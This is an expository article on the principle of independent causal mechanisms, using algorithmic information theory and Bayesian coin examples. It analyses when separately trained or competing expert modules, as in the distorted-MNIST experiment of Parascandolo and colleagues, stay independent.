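# Independent causal mechanisms: why separately trained modules stay independent, and what this offers when the data distribution changes

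## What it means for causal mechanisms to be independent

A causal mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. Examples are the physics that makes a mountain colder than a valley and the biology by which a disease produces a symptom. The principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM) is the assumption that the mechanisms of a system neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. Researchers in causal inference use it to work out which of two variables is the cause, and researchers in machine learning use it to reason about models that must work on data unlike their training data. In 2018 Parascandolo, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf extended it from processes in the world to trained models, arguing that models trained separately on data from independent mechanisms are themselves independent. How much that argument establishes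 depends on what "independent" means, which here differs from its usual meaning in statistics.

### Altitude and temperature

The standard example comes from the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017). Weather stations record their altitude A and their average annual temperature T. The two are correlated, but correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't show which one causes the other. If engineers built an enormous heating system around a city, its temperature would rise and its altitude would stay the same. If they could lift the city by a kilometre, it would get colder. Outside changes like these are called interventions, and their different results are the reason for holding that altitude causes temperature and not the reverse.

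A causal graph records the conclusion as an arrow, A → T. It has one node for each variable, with an arrow from every variable to those it directly affects, and (in the usual case) no loops. The variables with arrows into X_i are its parents, written PA_i. A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the rule as

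X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where f_i is a fixed function and U_i is a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms of different variables are statistically independent; if they were not, some common cause would be missing from the graph. For the weather stations the model has two lines, A := U_A and T := f(A, U_T). The sign := marks an assignment, so one may not rearrange the second line to make altitude a function of temperature. An intervention replaces a single line and keeps the rest, which is how Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it. The heating system replaces the rule for T. The rule for A stays.

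A function together with its noise amounts to a conditional distribution. Here that is P(T|A), the spread of temperatures at each altitude, and "mechanism" can refer to either form. The graph then picks out one way of writing the joint distribution of all the variables, the causal factorisation:

P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1|PA_1) × … × P(X_n|PA_n)

For the stations, the causal factorisation is P(A)P(T|A). P(T)P(A|T) is equally valid in probability theory, and within one dataset the two products agree on every pair of values. They differ in whether any factor can be reused on a second dataset. Suppose one set of stations is in Austria and the other in Switzerland. P(A) differs because the terrain does, but air cools with height in much the same way in both countries, so P(T|A) should be about the same. The causal factorisation therefore has a factor that carries over from one country to the other,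 while P(T) and P(A|T) both change.

Suppose that every station is either on a mountain or in a valley, and that in both countries a station counts as cold with probability 0.8 on a mountain and 0.2 in a valley. In the first country, half of the stations are on mountains, so half of all stations are cold, and 80 per cent of the cold ones are on mountains. In the second country, only a fifth of the stations are on mountains, so 32 per cent of all stations are cold, and 50 per cent of the cold ones are on mountains. Changing P(A) alone changes both P(T) and P(A|T), because each depends on both the terrain, P(A), and the physics, P(T|A).

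No theorem guarantees that P(T|A) is the same in two countries, and Schölkopf and colleagues claim only that it may be invariant or close to it. Temperature also depends on latitude and distance from the sea, so P(T|A) would differ between countries that differed in these, unless the graph included them as further causes.

### The principle and its two halves

Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, states the ICM principle as the claim that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". The two verbs make two separate demands:

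- Influence: changing one mechanism P(X_i|PA_i) does not change any other mechanism P(X_j|PA_j).
- Inform: knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about another.

Moving the weather stations downhill does not alter the atmosphere, so the stations' altitudes do not influence the mechanism that relates altitude to temperature. They do not inform us about it either, since a complete list of them would not help a physicist work out how fast air cools with height.

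A system can satisfy the influence half of the principle and still violate the information half. Schölkopf illustrates the principle with human vision, which normally relies on an object being independent of the position from which someone looks at it. The Beuchet chair is an optical illusion made of two separate objects that look like one chair from a single viewpoint. A viewer who steps aside does not move the objects, so there is no influence, but anyone who knows that viewpoint knows a good deal about where the objects must be, because the builder placed them to suit it. A virtual-reality headset, his example of an extreme violation, violates the influence half because the displayed scene changes whenever the head moves.

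Schölkopf traces the influence half to econometrics, where Trygve Haavelmo assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of an economic model leaves the others unchanged. Economists called this property autonomy, and John Aldrich, in a 1989 survey of the discussion, held that the most basic question to ask of any relation is how autonomous it is. Under Herbert Simon's related invariance criterion, the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Judea Pearl then brought autonomy into the theory of causal graphs, arguing that a mechanism remains the same when outside influences act on the others. The inform half came much later. Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx proposed that the shortest description of a joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of its causal conditionals, and Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) built a general theory on this idea in *Causal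 inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (journal version 2010).

Both halves concern the mechanisms, not the variables. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, although the mechanisms behind them are independent. Even if we raised the chance of a cold station to 0.99 on mountains and lowered it to 0.01 in valleys, so that altitude almost determined temperature, the mechanisms would be as independent as before. In most causal graphs, many variables depend on one another while every mechanism is independent of the rest. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that machine-learning researchers sometimes loosely identify "disentangled" representations with statistically independent ones, which confuses independence between mechanisms with independence between variables.

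The ICM principle is also broader than independence of the noise terms. Schölkopf considers a cause X between 0 and 1 and an effect Y := f(X), where f is a strictly increasing function onto the same range. Without a second noise term, independence of noise imposes no constraint here, but the ICM principle still requires the density of X and the function f to be unrelated. For such a function, the density of Y at a point y equals the density of X at the matching point, multiplied by the slope of the inverse function at y. If X is uniform, its density is constant and contains no information about f. The density of Y, however, is exactly the slope of the inverse function, so anyone who knows the distribution of the effect can reconstruct f completely. This asymmetry between the causal and reverse directions holds more generally. If the density of X is uncorrelated with the slope of f, then the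 density of Y is correlated with the slope of the inverse, except where f leaves every value unchanged.

### Measuring shared information

A correlation between a density and a slope serves for this one kind of model. Janzing and Schölkopf wanted a measure that would apply to any two mechanisms, and took it from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed general-purpose computer (formally, a universal Turing machine). A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million, since there is normally no shorter way to give them than to list them. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

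I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. Take 1,000 coin tosses and a copy of them. Each string alone needs about 1,000 bits, and so does the pair, so the mutual information is about 1,000. With two separate runs of 1,000 tosses the pair needs about 2,000 bits, and the mutual information is close to zero.

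Unlike ordinary correlation, this quantity applies to single objects. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, describe two companies selling T-shirts with the same sophisticated pattern. Nobody would believe that the designers had arrived at it independently. But the pattern has to be sophisticated. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same string of 1,000 bits. This would suggest collusion, unless the string is the binary expansion of π. A short program prints π, so K(x) is small, the two strings can have little information in common, and the coincidence needs little explanation.

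To apply the measure to mechanisms, we encode each conditional distribution as a string. Janzing and Schölkopf picture P(X) as a source that emits values of X, and P(Y|X) as a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. If I(P(X):P(Y|X)) is large, the source and machine must have some connection beyond the values that pass between them, such as a common designer. Part of the ICM principle is that mechanisms do not inform each other, which here means that this mutual information vanishes.

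In their worked example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve of width σ around μ + λX. The distribution of Y then has two humps and is described by three numbers, μ, λ and σ. In the causal direction, P(X) is a fair coin and needs almost no description, so it has almost no information to share with P(Y|X). In the reverse direction, P(X|Y) is an S-shaped curve centred at μ, with a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Both quantities are already contained in the description of P(Y), so if the three parameters are independent of one another, the mutual information between P(Y) and P(X|Y) is K(μ) + K(λ/σ²). If Y caused X, the mechanism's curve would have to be centred exactly midway between the humps of an unrelated P(Y) and have exactly the matching steepness. If the curve were shifted slightly, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves. One can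 therefore reject Y → X without considering X → Y.

For some distributions, we cannot use the principle to tell cause from effect. For example, when X and Y are jointly Gaussian and linearly related, Janzing and Steudel find that knowing P(X|Y) does not help describe P(Y), so the mechanisms look independent in both directions.

A more general difficulty is that nobody can compute the measure, because no program finds K(x) for every x. A file compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), but subtracting one upper bound from others gives no bound on the mutual information. The value also depends on the computer chosen. Switching to another changes K by at most a constant, which stops mattering as strings get longer but may matter a good deal for two given objects. Janzing and Schölkopf accordingly leave open how large I(x:y) must be to count as dependence, and compare the choice to that of a cut-off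 in a statistical test. Distributions also have to be described only to some chosen accuracy, because a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number would otherwise have infinite complexity.

The verdict depends on background knowledge too. The genomes of two unrelated people have an enormous amount of information in common simply because both people are human, and most of it disappears once "human" counts as given. Presumably the same goes for mechanisms: any two processes in the atmosphere share the laws of physics, and it is only relative to those laws that they could be independent. Janzing and Schölkopf do not try to prove that mechanisms are independent in this sense. Their own causal theory already assumes it, so a proof from that theory would be circular, and they adopt it as a first principle. What they supply for the inform half is an exact definition and no direct test. (A statistical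 formulation does exist for exchangeable data, in which the order of the observations makes no difference, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Finetti*.)

### When the distribution changes

Most of machine learning rests on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and none depends on the others. The classical guarantees that a model with low training error will also have low error on new data hold only under this assumption. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one people use it on. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen mention vision systems that recognise cows well but may miss a cow on a beach, because cows and beaches seldom appear together in the training pictures.

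The causal factorisation gives a way to locate a shift. A joint distribution is the product of its mechanisms, so if it has changed, at least one mechanism must have changed. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms, which they call sparse mechanism shift. In a non-causal factorisation, they expect a small change to affect many factors at once, as with the two invented countries, where a single change of terrain altered both P(T) and P(A|T).

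They describe sparse mechanism shift in one place as a consequence of the ICM principle and in another as a hypothesis consistent with it. The second description is safer, because the influence half of the principle rules out only that a change in one mechanism causes a change in another. Several mechanisms can still change at the same time, each for its own reasons. If a system had ten independent mechanisms and each had an even chance of being different in a new country, five would differ on average, and the principle would still hold. For shifts to be sparse, changes in mechanisms must also be rare. How rare they are is an empirical question, and the answer may be quite different for weather stations and hospitals.

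## Ten image distortions in ten separate datasets: why the learned modules are independent

In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) apply the ICM principle to images. They take MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pad each digit to 32 by 32 pixels, scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, and distort the digits in ten ways. Eight distortions shift the image by 4 pixels, each in a different direction (up, down, left, right and the four diagonals). Another inverts the contrast by replacing each pixel value v with 1 − v. The last adds random noise from a bell curve with variance 0.25 and clips the result to the original range. Each distortion is a mechanism in the sense of the previous section, with the clean image as cause and the distorted image as effect.

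In their notation, P is the distribution of clean digits and the mechanisms are functions M_1, …, M_N, with N = 10. Applying M_j to a digit from P gives a distorted digit, and the distribution of such digits is Q_j = M_j(P). A dataset D_j is a sample from Q_j, and a module E_j is a neural network that learns from D_j. In their experiments the modules learn to undo the distortions, so the module for left shifts moves digits to the right.

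Suppose we have ten datasets, one for each distortion, and train one module on each. Parascandolo and colleagues claim that this yields "independent (approximations of the) mechanisms regardless of the properties of the training procedure". They argue that the datasets come from independent mechanisms, and that training the modules separately cannot make them dependent on each other. They add that the modules are independent even if they approximate the mechanisms poorly.

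The paper makes this claim in a single paragraph, as a contrast to its own experiment, which starts from a shuffled mixture where the modules have to compete for images. No result in the paper tests the claim, so it depends entirely on the argument. An appendix defines mechanisms as independent when their algorithmic mutual information vanishes, but the paper does not derive the claim from that definition. The derivation is short and shows that the claim needs a qualification missing from the original wording.

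### From mechanisms to modules

The nodes of a causal graph are usually variables. Janzing and Schölkopf also draw graphs whose nodes are single objects, such as a text, a genome, a machine or a batch of measurements, with an arrow wherever one object had a direct part in producing another. A mechanism can be such an object. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, who use the theory to trace anomalies to their root causes, give every mechanism a node with no arrows into it, and regard this placement as the real content of the independence assumption. For two of the ten distortions, the graph is:

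M_1 → D_1 → E_1

M_2 → D_2 → E_2

D_1 ← P → D_2

E_1 ← A → E_2

Here A is everything the training runs have in common: the training procedure, the code, the settings and the clean digits that the modules' outputs are supposed to resemble.

To get from the graph to a statement about shared information, we need conditional versions of the earlier measures. Let z* be the shortest program that prints z, and K(x|z*) the length of the shortest program that prints x when z* is available for free. The information that x and y share beyond what z already contains is

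I(x:y|z*) = K(x|z*) + K(y|z*) − K(x,y|z*)

The algorithmic Markov condition relates this quantity to the arrows. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no further information with anything except its own effects. Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and one extra input. The extra inputs share no information with one another. For D_1, the extra input is the random selection of digits and noise in the sample.

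They also prove that the condition is equivalent to d-separation, a rule for reading independence off a graph. To check whether two objects are independent given certain others, we follow every path between them, ignoring arrow direction. An object z in the middle of a chain (→ z →) or a fork (← z →) blocks the path if we know z. Where two arrows meet (→ z ←), z blocks the path unless we know z or one of its effects. If every path is blocked, the two objects share no information beyond what we already know.

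Two paths connect E_1 with E_2. One runs through D_1, the digit distribution P and D_2, and knowing P blocks it. The other runs through A, and knowing A blocks it. No path runs through M_1 and M_2, because they have no common cause. So I(E_1:E_2|(A,P)*) is zero up to an additive constant, and the same holds for any other pair of the ten modules.

A second derivation explains why the training procedure doesn't matter. According to a lemma that Janzing and Schölkopf use, if a short program computes z from x, then z has no more information in common with a third object than x has, up to a constant. Suppose that knowing module E_1 saved 500 bits in describing dataset D_2. Anyone who had D_1 could run A on it, obtain E_1 and save the same 500 bits, so D_1 itself must share about 500 bits with D_2. Applying the lemma once to each module gives

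I(A(D_1):A(D_2)) ≤ I(D_1:D_2) + constant

The argument assumes only that the procedure is a program that can be run. The procedure could be gradient descent, a lookup table or code with a serious bug. The constant depends on the length of A, so it is negligible only if A is short compared with the amount of information involved.

The right-hand side of this inequality is not zero, because both datasets consist of handwritten digits. A compressor that has processed thousands of shifted digits has information about pen strokes that lets it encode noisy digits in fewer bits. The mechanisms are independent of each other, but the datasets are independent only given P, so the claim should be that the modules are independent given A and P. Two modules may both contain a model of pen strokes (one that removes noise presumably needs it), but this would not be evidence that their mechanisms were related.

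The learned modules are statistically independent because they are functions of independent samples, but this shows almost nothing about whether they do different jobs. If we hold the mechanisms fixed, two separately drawn samples are statistically independent even when the same mechanism produced both. Two networks trained on separate samples of left-shifted digits would therefore count as statistically independent while doing the same job. Janzing and Schölkopf construct a case of this kind. A random string of n bits determines which of two biased coins to toss at each of n positions, and two people each record many rounds of tosses. Their records are statistically independent by construction, yet the string can be inferred from either record, which saves about n bits in describing the other. The algorithmic measure captures this shared string, which statistical dependence between the records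 misses.

### Two labelled coins

Probability theory can express the claim as well, provided that we treat the mechanisms as unknown. Let θ_1 and θ_2 stand for what we would like to learn about two mechanisms. Assume that our prior beliefs about them are independent, so that p(θ_1,θ_2) = p(θ_1)p(θ_2), and that each dataset depends on its own mechanism only. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p(D_1|θ_1)p(D_2|θ_2). No factor in the product contains both θ_1 and θ_2, so

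p(θ_1,θ_2|D_1,D_2) = p(θ_1|D_1) p(θ_2|D_2)

Suppose we have two coins. Each lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and the two values are equally likely. The coins are labelled, so we always know which one we tossed. Coin 1 lands heads once.

| Heads probability of coin 1 | Heads probability of coin 2 | Belief before the toss | Belief after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
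| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The chance that coin 1 is the 0.8 coin has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance for coin 2 is still 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.5. If coin 2 then lands tails, its chance drops to 0.2, while coin 1's stays at 0.8. However many tosses follow, each coin's results change only our beliefs about that coin.

All of this depends on the prior. Suppose instead that one press stamped both coins in a single run, so that either both are 0.8 coins or both are 0.2 coins. Then a single head from coin 1 also raises the chance that coin 2 is a 0.8 coin to 0.8, even though nobody has tossed coin 2. The conclusions about the two coins depend on each other even though we kept the data separate and labelled. Separate training adds no dependence, but it can't remove dependence that is already in the prior.

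The formula above assumes that someone applies Bayes' rule correctly, whereas Parascandolo and colleagues make their claim for any procedure. This stronger claim also holds for the original coins. A statistician who mistakenly takes every head as evidence for the 0.2 coin will reach bad conclusions about both coins, but his conclusion about coin 1 still depends only on the tosses of coin 1.

Shared causes such as P also have a Bayesian counterpart. Janzing and Schölkopf note that the tosses of one coin are independent only for somebody who knows its bias, since for anyone else each toss is evidence about the bias and so about the other tosses. In the ten datasets, the digit distribution P corresponds to the coin's bias. A person who has never seen handwriting learns something about the noisy digits from the shifted ones, but no longer does once they know P.

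### What separate training runs still share

Modules are trained separately when each one fits only data from its own mechanism and shares no parameters or gradients with the others. Their training runs may still share much else, and the MNIST experiment includes several examples to watch for.

Shared source images can also make the datasets dependent. If all ten datasets were made by distorting the same 30,000 digits, they would have nearly all their content in common, because shifts and contrast inversion lose almost nothing of the original. The datasets would not be independent even given P, because the particular list of images would be another common cause. Two networks large enough to memorise some of their training images might well memorise the same ones. Parascandolo and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half, distort one half and keep the other as clean examples, so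 no distorted digit has its own original among the clean ones. To keep the datasets independent, a separate-training design would also have to give each mechanism different digits or treat the list of images as known.

A second path runs through the discriminator, a network that scores how much an image resembles a clean digit. All ten modules learn from this one discriminator rather than from correct answers, and it keeps learning from both clean digits and the modules' output. Images from D_2 therefore affect the output of E_2, which affects the discriminator, which affects E_1. Knowing A and P does not block this path. Knowing the finished discriminator as well wouldn't help, because both modules helped to shape it, and knowing a common effect of two objects can make them dependent. A discriminator trained on clean digits in advance and then kept fixed would not create this path, because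 it would be part of A.

Pretraining raises a similar problem. Before the competition starts, each module learns to reproduce its input unchanged, which the experimenters found made training faster and more reliable. The images for this stage come from the distorted dataset, which mixes all ten distortions. This does no harm when the modules compete over mixed data, but in a separate-training design every module would have learned from every mechanism's data before its own training began.

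How much a shared starting point matters depends on how many bits it takes to describe. Each module has about 27,000 parameters, so at 32 bits per parameter, its weights can contain up to about 860,000 bits of information. Two modules that start from the same pretrained weights can have up to that much in common. If both instead start from random weights generated from the same 32-bit seed, their initial weights are also identical, but a short program can expand the seed into those weights, so the seed adds only 32 bits and a constant to the information they share. Comparing weights one by one would not reveal this difference. Large pretrained networks are a harder case because, for language-model experts built from one base model, "independent given A" means independent given the base model, and that may leave out most of what each expert contains.

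Learning two modules from one dataset creates dependence between them, even if they are meant to capture different mechanisms. Suppose we estimate both the spread of altitudes, P(A), and the effect of altitude on temperature, P(T|A), from one list of weather stations. Janzing and Schölkopf see no reason to expect two such estimates to be independent, even when the true mechanisms are, because both depend on which altitudes are on the list. If only three stations lie above 2,000 metres, the estimate of P(A) will be low above that height, and the estimate of P(T|A) will be unreliable there.

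Their remedy is partial separation. They select a subsample of the stations by altitude alone, for example so that all altitudes are equally common, and estimate P(T|A) from it. The estimates of P(T|A) and P(A) can then share at most as much information as the subsample's altitudes share with the estimate of P(A), and a good choice of subsample keeps this amount small. If the estimates share more than this, one should reject the hypothesis that altitude causes temperature.

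### Whether the ten distortions are independent

The derivation so far assumes that the M_j share no information. Eight of the ten distortions are shifts, which look like a poor example of this. A program that shifts an image 4 pixels to the left becomes one that shifts it upwards if we change the direction, and three bits are enough to pick one of eight directions. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that if two mechanisms were closely related, we would expect to be able to mimic one by applying the other and then a simple further step. A 4-pixel left shift is the same as a 4-pixel right shift followed by an 8-pixel left shift, except for the pixels lost at the edges. By this rule the shifts are related, and in the run that the paper describes in detail, one module tried to handle both left and down-left shifts until about iteration 750.

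The formal definition doesn't settle whether the ten distortions are independent, because they are too simple. Each takes only a line or two of code, so the information two shifts share is likely to be smaller than the constant that depends on the choice of computer. The digits of π were too simple to prove collusion for the same reason. The left and right shifts therefore count as independent, but so would the left shift and an exact copy of itself.

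The premise rules out more when the mechanisms are complicated, because they could share more information. Suppose each distortion scrambles the image's 1,024 pixels in some fixed random order. There are 1,024! possible orders, so describing a typical one takes about 8,800 bits. Ten orders drawn separately share almost no information, and modules that learned to undo them would share nothing beyond A and P. If a programmer instead made the ten by copying one order and swapping a few pixels in each copy, any two would share nearly 8,800 bits. Modules that learned to undo these would share most of that information, however carefully we separated their training.

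### Mechanisms with a common origin

*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference* (2015) states that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect have zero algorithmic mutual information if they are "independently chosen by nature". The programmer with the copied scramblings violates this condition, and so does any designer who reuses a design. Janzing and Schölkopf mention two machines that emit the same string because one engineer built both. More generally, if two objects arise from their causes by the same complex rule, Janzing and Schölkopf postulate a further causal link to explain the similarity.

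In the graph, this link is a new node G with arrows to M_1 and M_2. It opens a path between the modules that knowing A and P doesn't block, so they are independent only given A, P and G. Two phone cameras from one manufacturer probably use much the same sharpening and noise reduction, and modules that learned separately to undo each camera's processing would both contain parts of the manufacturer's design. Evolution can also create such a link. Mouse and human livers break down drugs by related chemistry inherited from a common ancestor, so models of drug breakdown in the two species may resemble each other even if no researcher ever combined the two sets of measurements.

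It is hard to say in general how often causes and mechanisms are independent in nature. In his lecture slides *The principle of independent conditionals and the Arrow of Time*, Janzing approaches the question by asking what one could change in a given system. His example is a solar cell, where the radiation reaching it is the cause and the power it generates is the effect. Moving the cell into the shade changes the cause, whereas using less efficient cells or changing the temperature changes the mechanism. He grants that some operations change both. Moving a cell from shade into full sun presumably does, since it also warms the cell. He considers it hard to find an operation that changes P(effect) without affecting P(cause|effect), or the other way round. This makes independence plausible for solar cells, but only as a matter of degree, and one would have to go through the possible changes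 again for a new system.

A mechanism can also fail the test because researchers have described it at the wrong level. *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* (2023) simulates three genes over time, where the first regulates the second and the second regulates the third. It compares P(G_3|G_2) at the moment of measurement with and without an intervention on the first gene. The paper concludes that the ICM principle does not hold in general if one treats mechanisms that work through time as static. A likely reason is that the current amount of the third gene's product depends on earlier amounts of the second's, which a snapshot leaves out. The biochemistry may well consist of independent mechanisms, but the conditional distributions in the snapshots are not independent, and a module trained on snapshots will learn those distributions.

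### Independent modules that do not work

The claim holds even if training fails, so it does not imply that a module works well. A network that returns a blank image for every input has a very short description, so it shares almost no information with any other module. A network left with meaningless weights by failed training may have a long description and still share nothing. Both are independent of the other nine modules in the sense the claim uses.

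For the same reason, the independence of two modules is only weak evidence that their mechanisms are independent. The inequality sets an upper limit on what modules share, and training can destroy information that the datasets had in common. Two bad modules could therefore be independent even if their mechanisms were closely related, like the programmer's scramblings. It would be more informative to find that two modules shared much more than A and P could account for, because then either some data or judgements had leaked from one training run to the other, or the mechanisms had a common origin.

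A module can also fail in less obvious ways. The training data contain no pairs of a distorted digit and its clean original, so a module is trained only to produce outputs that look like draws from P. Suppose that 3s and 5s are equally common, and that the module for left shifts turned every shifted 3 into a clean 5 and every shifted 5 into a clean 3, with the usual variety of handwriting. The distribution of its outputs would match P exactly, so no check on the outputs alone could detect the error. The module would get every 3 and 5 wrong even though it was independent of the other nine.

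## The same distortions shuffled into one dataset: what pooling removes

In their actual experiment, Parascandolo and colleagues shuffled the distorted digits into one dataset and kept no record of which distortion each image had undergone. The argument for independence then fails, because every module can learn from every mechanism's images. Most of their runs still produced modules that each undo one distortion, but this result depends on the training procedure, which made no difference when the datasets were separate.

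### Lost labels and shared parameters

Pooling usually brings two changes at once. The data lose their labels (the record of which mechanism produced each item), and a single set of parameters learns from several mechanisms. Either change can happen without the other:

| | Separate parameters for each module | One set of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels kept | Separate training, even from a merged file | One network that receives the label as an extra input |
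| Labels lost | Several modules that must divide the data among themselves | One network trained on the shuffled data |

Merging the datasets does no harm if each row keeps a label for its distortion. Suppose we put all ten datasets into one file, add a column that names the distortion, and shuffle the rows. A training program reads each row and updates only the module that matches its label. Module 3 then learns only from the rows of D_3, in the order they appear in the file. Training module 3 on those rows alone, in the same order and from the same starting weights, would produce the same updates and the same final module. The derivation for separate datasets therefore covers this case too.

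It does so only if nothing else passes between the modules. Besides a shared discriminator, batch normalisation can also link them, because it rescales a network's internal values by their average and spread over the current batch of images. If all ten modules process a mixed batch before the program uses the labels, images from other mechanisms affect each module through those averages. Sorting the batch by label first avoids this.

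Without the label column, the program cannot determine which module to update. The shuffled dataset adds a node S to the previous section's graph, with an arrow from each D_j and an arrow to each E_j. The path E_1 ← S → E_2 stays open when we know only the training procedure and the digit distribution, so the modules may share information about any of the ten distortions.

If we keep the labels and share the parameters, the network doesn't have to infer where an image came from, but an update on a noisy digit also changes weights that the network uses for shifted ones. *TRACE* (2026), a method for systems whose mechanisms change over time, keeps the labels and gives each domain its own expert, but all the experts work on the output of one shared encoder, a network that turns raw observations into the underlying variables. Each expert fits data only from its own domain, but the encoder learns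 from every domain, so the experts are not strictly trained separately.

### The two coins without labels

To see what lost labels do on their own, return to the two coins, each of which lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Before every toss, someone now picks one of the coins at random, and we see only the result. The chance of a head is then the average of the two coins' heads probabilities. After one head, our beliefs are:

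| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Chance of a head | Belief after one head | Belief if the coins were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4225 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1225 |

Each coin now has a 0.65 chance of being a 0.8 coin. If our beliefs about the two coins were independent, the chance that both are 0.8 coins would be 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, but it is 0.40. The gap widens if a second toss of an unknown coin lands tails. Each coin's chance of being a 0.8 coin then returns to 0.5, so the chance that both are would be 0.25 under independence, but it is about 0.195.

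The coupling arises because we don't know which coin produced the head. If we learned that coin 1 is a 0.2 coin, the head would be more likely to have come from coin 2, and the probability that coin 2 is a 0.8 coin would rise from 0.65 to about 0.71. With labelled tosses, learning about coin 1 would not change the probabilities for coin 2.

In the formula, each labelled toss contributed a factor that contained either θ_1 or θ_2. An unlabelled toss x contributes

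½ p(x|θ_1) + ½ p(x|θ_2)

which contains both. For n tosses, multiplying these factors out gives 2^n terms, one for each way of assigning the tosses to the coins. Within any one assignment the beliefs about the coins are independent, exactly as before. But we have to average over the assignments, and an average of independent distributions is not usually independent. After the single head, the assignment to coin 1 gives the coins chances of 0.8 and 0.5, and the assignment to coin 2 gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Either way the joint chance is 0.40, while the averages are 0.65 for each coin.

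In statistical terms, a lost label is a missing value. Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, prove that if our prior beliefs about a cause and its mechanism are independent, they stay independent after we see data, even if some records list the cause without its effect. They also report an older result by Heckerman and colleagues that such independence holds for complete data but not in general when values are missing. Which value is missing matters for the coins because the probability of a record without an effect depends only on the cause's parameters, while a record without a label could have come from either mechanism.

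More tosses may not help. If the share of heads settles at one half, we become certain that one coin is a 0.8 coin and the other a 0.2 coin, but never learn which is which. Each coin still has a 0.5 chance of being a 0.8 coin, but the chance that both are goes to zero, so our beliefs about the two coins remain dependent. This dependence is harmless if we only want a good model of each coin and don't mind which we call coin 1. The problem would be worse if the coins could have any bias, because we can learn only the average of the two biases from the share of heads. A pair of fair coins would produce sequences with the same probabilities as a 0.8 coin and a 0.2 coin, so no learning procedure could recover the two mechanisms.

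But suppose the person tosses each chosen coin ten times before choosing again, and reports the ten results together. A group with eight heads is 4,096 times as likely to come from a 0.8 coin as from a 0.2 coin, so the results usually identify the coin. An image resembles such a group more than a single toss, because one distortion affects all of its 1,024 pixels. Each lost label carried about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten), and anyone who knows what clean digits look like should be able to recover most of that from the image. A digit with inverted contrast has a white background, and a shifted one is off-centre. So the shuffled images probably contain enough information to sort them by distortion again, but a learning procedure has to find it.

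### Competition in place of labels

Parascandolo and colleagues keep the parameters of their modules separate and let the modules sort the images by competition. Each expert first goes through the pretraining already described, for at most 500 rounds or until its squared error falls below 0.002, and so starts near the identity map, which leaves every image as it is. Each round of the competition then goes as follows:

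1. Every expert processes the same batch of 32 distorted digits, each with a randomly chosen distortion.
2. The discriminator scores every output by how much it resembles a clean digit.
3. For each image, the expert with the highest-scoring output wins. Only the winner's parameters change, in the direction that would raise its score.
4. The discriminator trains to give clean digits high scores and the outputs of all the experts, winners and losers, low ones.

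If c is the score and θ_1, …, θ_N′ are the parameters of N′ experts, the experts' goal is to maximise the average over distorted images x′ of

max_j c(E_j(x′))

so an image counts as solved once any one expert restores it. Choosing the winner amounts to guessing the missing label. Early guesses are little better than chance, but an expert that happens to do slightly better on noisy digits wins more of them, trains on them and gets better still.

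The derivation from the previous section doesn't apply to experts trained this way, because each expert's training set depends on all the others. Whether expert 1 learns from an image depends on how well the other nine did on it. (The experts also use batch normalisation and process the same mixed batches.) Once the guesses are always right, each expert receives only its own mechanism's images, and the arrangement comes close to separate training with a shared discriminator. But by then the experts have learned from one another's data. The method has no term that measures or penalises dependence between experts, and the experiments tested whether the experts do different jobs but didn't measure how much information they share.

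### Results on the ten distortions

Parascandolo and colleagues ran the procedure ten times with ten experts and ten distortions, for 2,000 rounds each time. In seven runs, every expert learned to undo exactly one distortion. In each of the other three, one expert undid two distortions, one undid none, and the remaining eight undid one each.

The experts specialised fully in seven of the ten runs that started near the identity map and in none of the ten that started from random weights. Only one of the random-weight runs had arguably good results, and even there one expert undid two distortions and another undid none. An additional run of 10,000 rounds from random weights did no better. One expert could win images from many distortions early on, and the others then rarely caught up.

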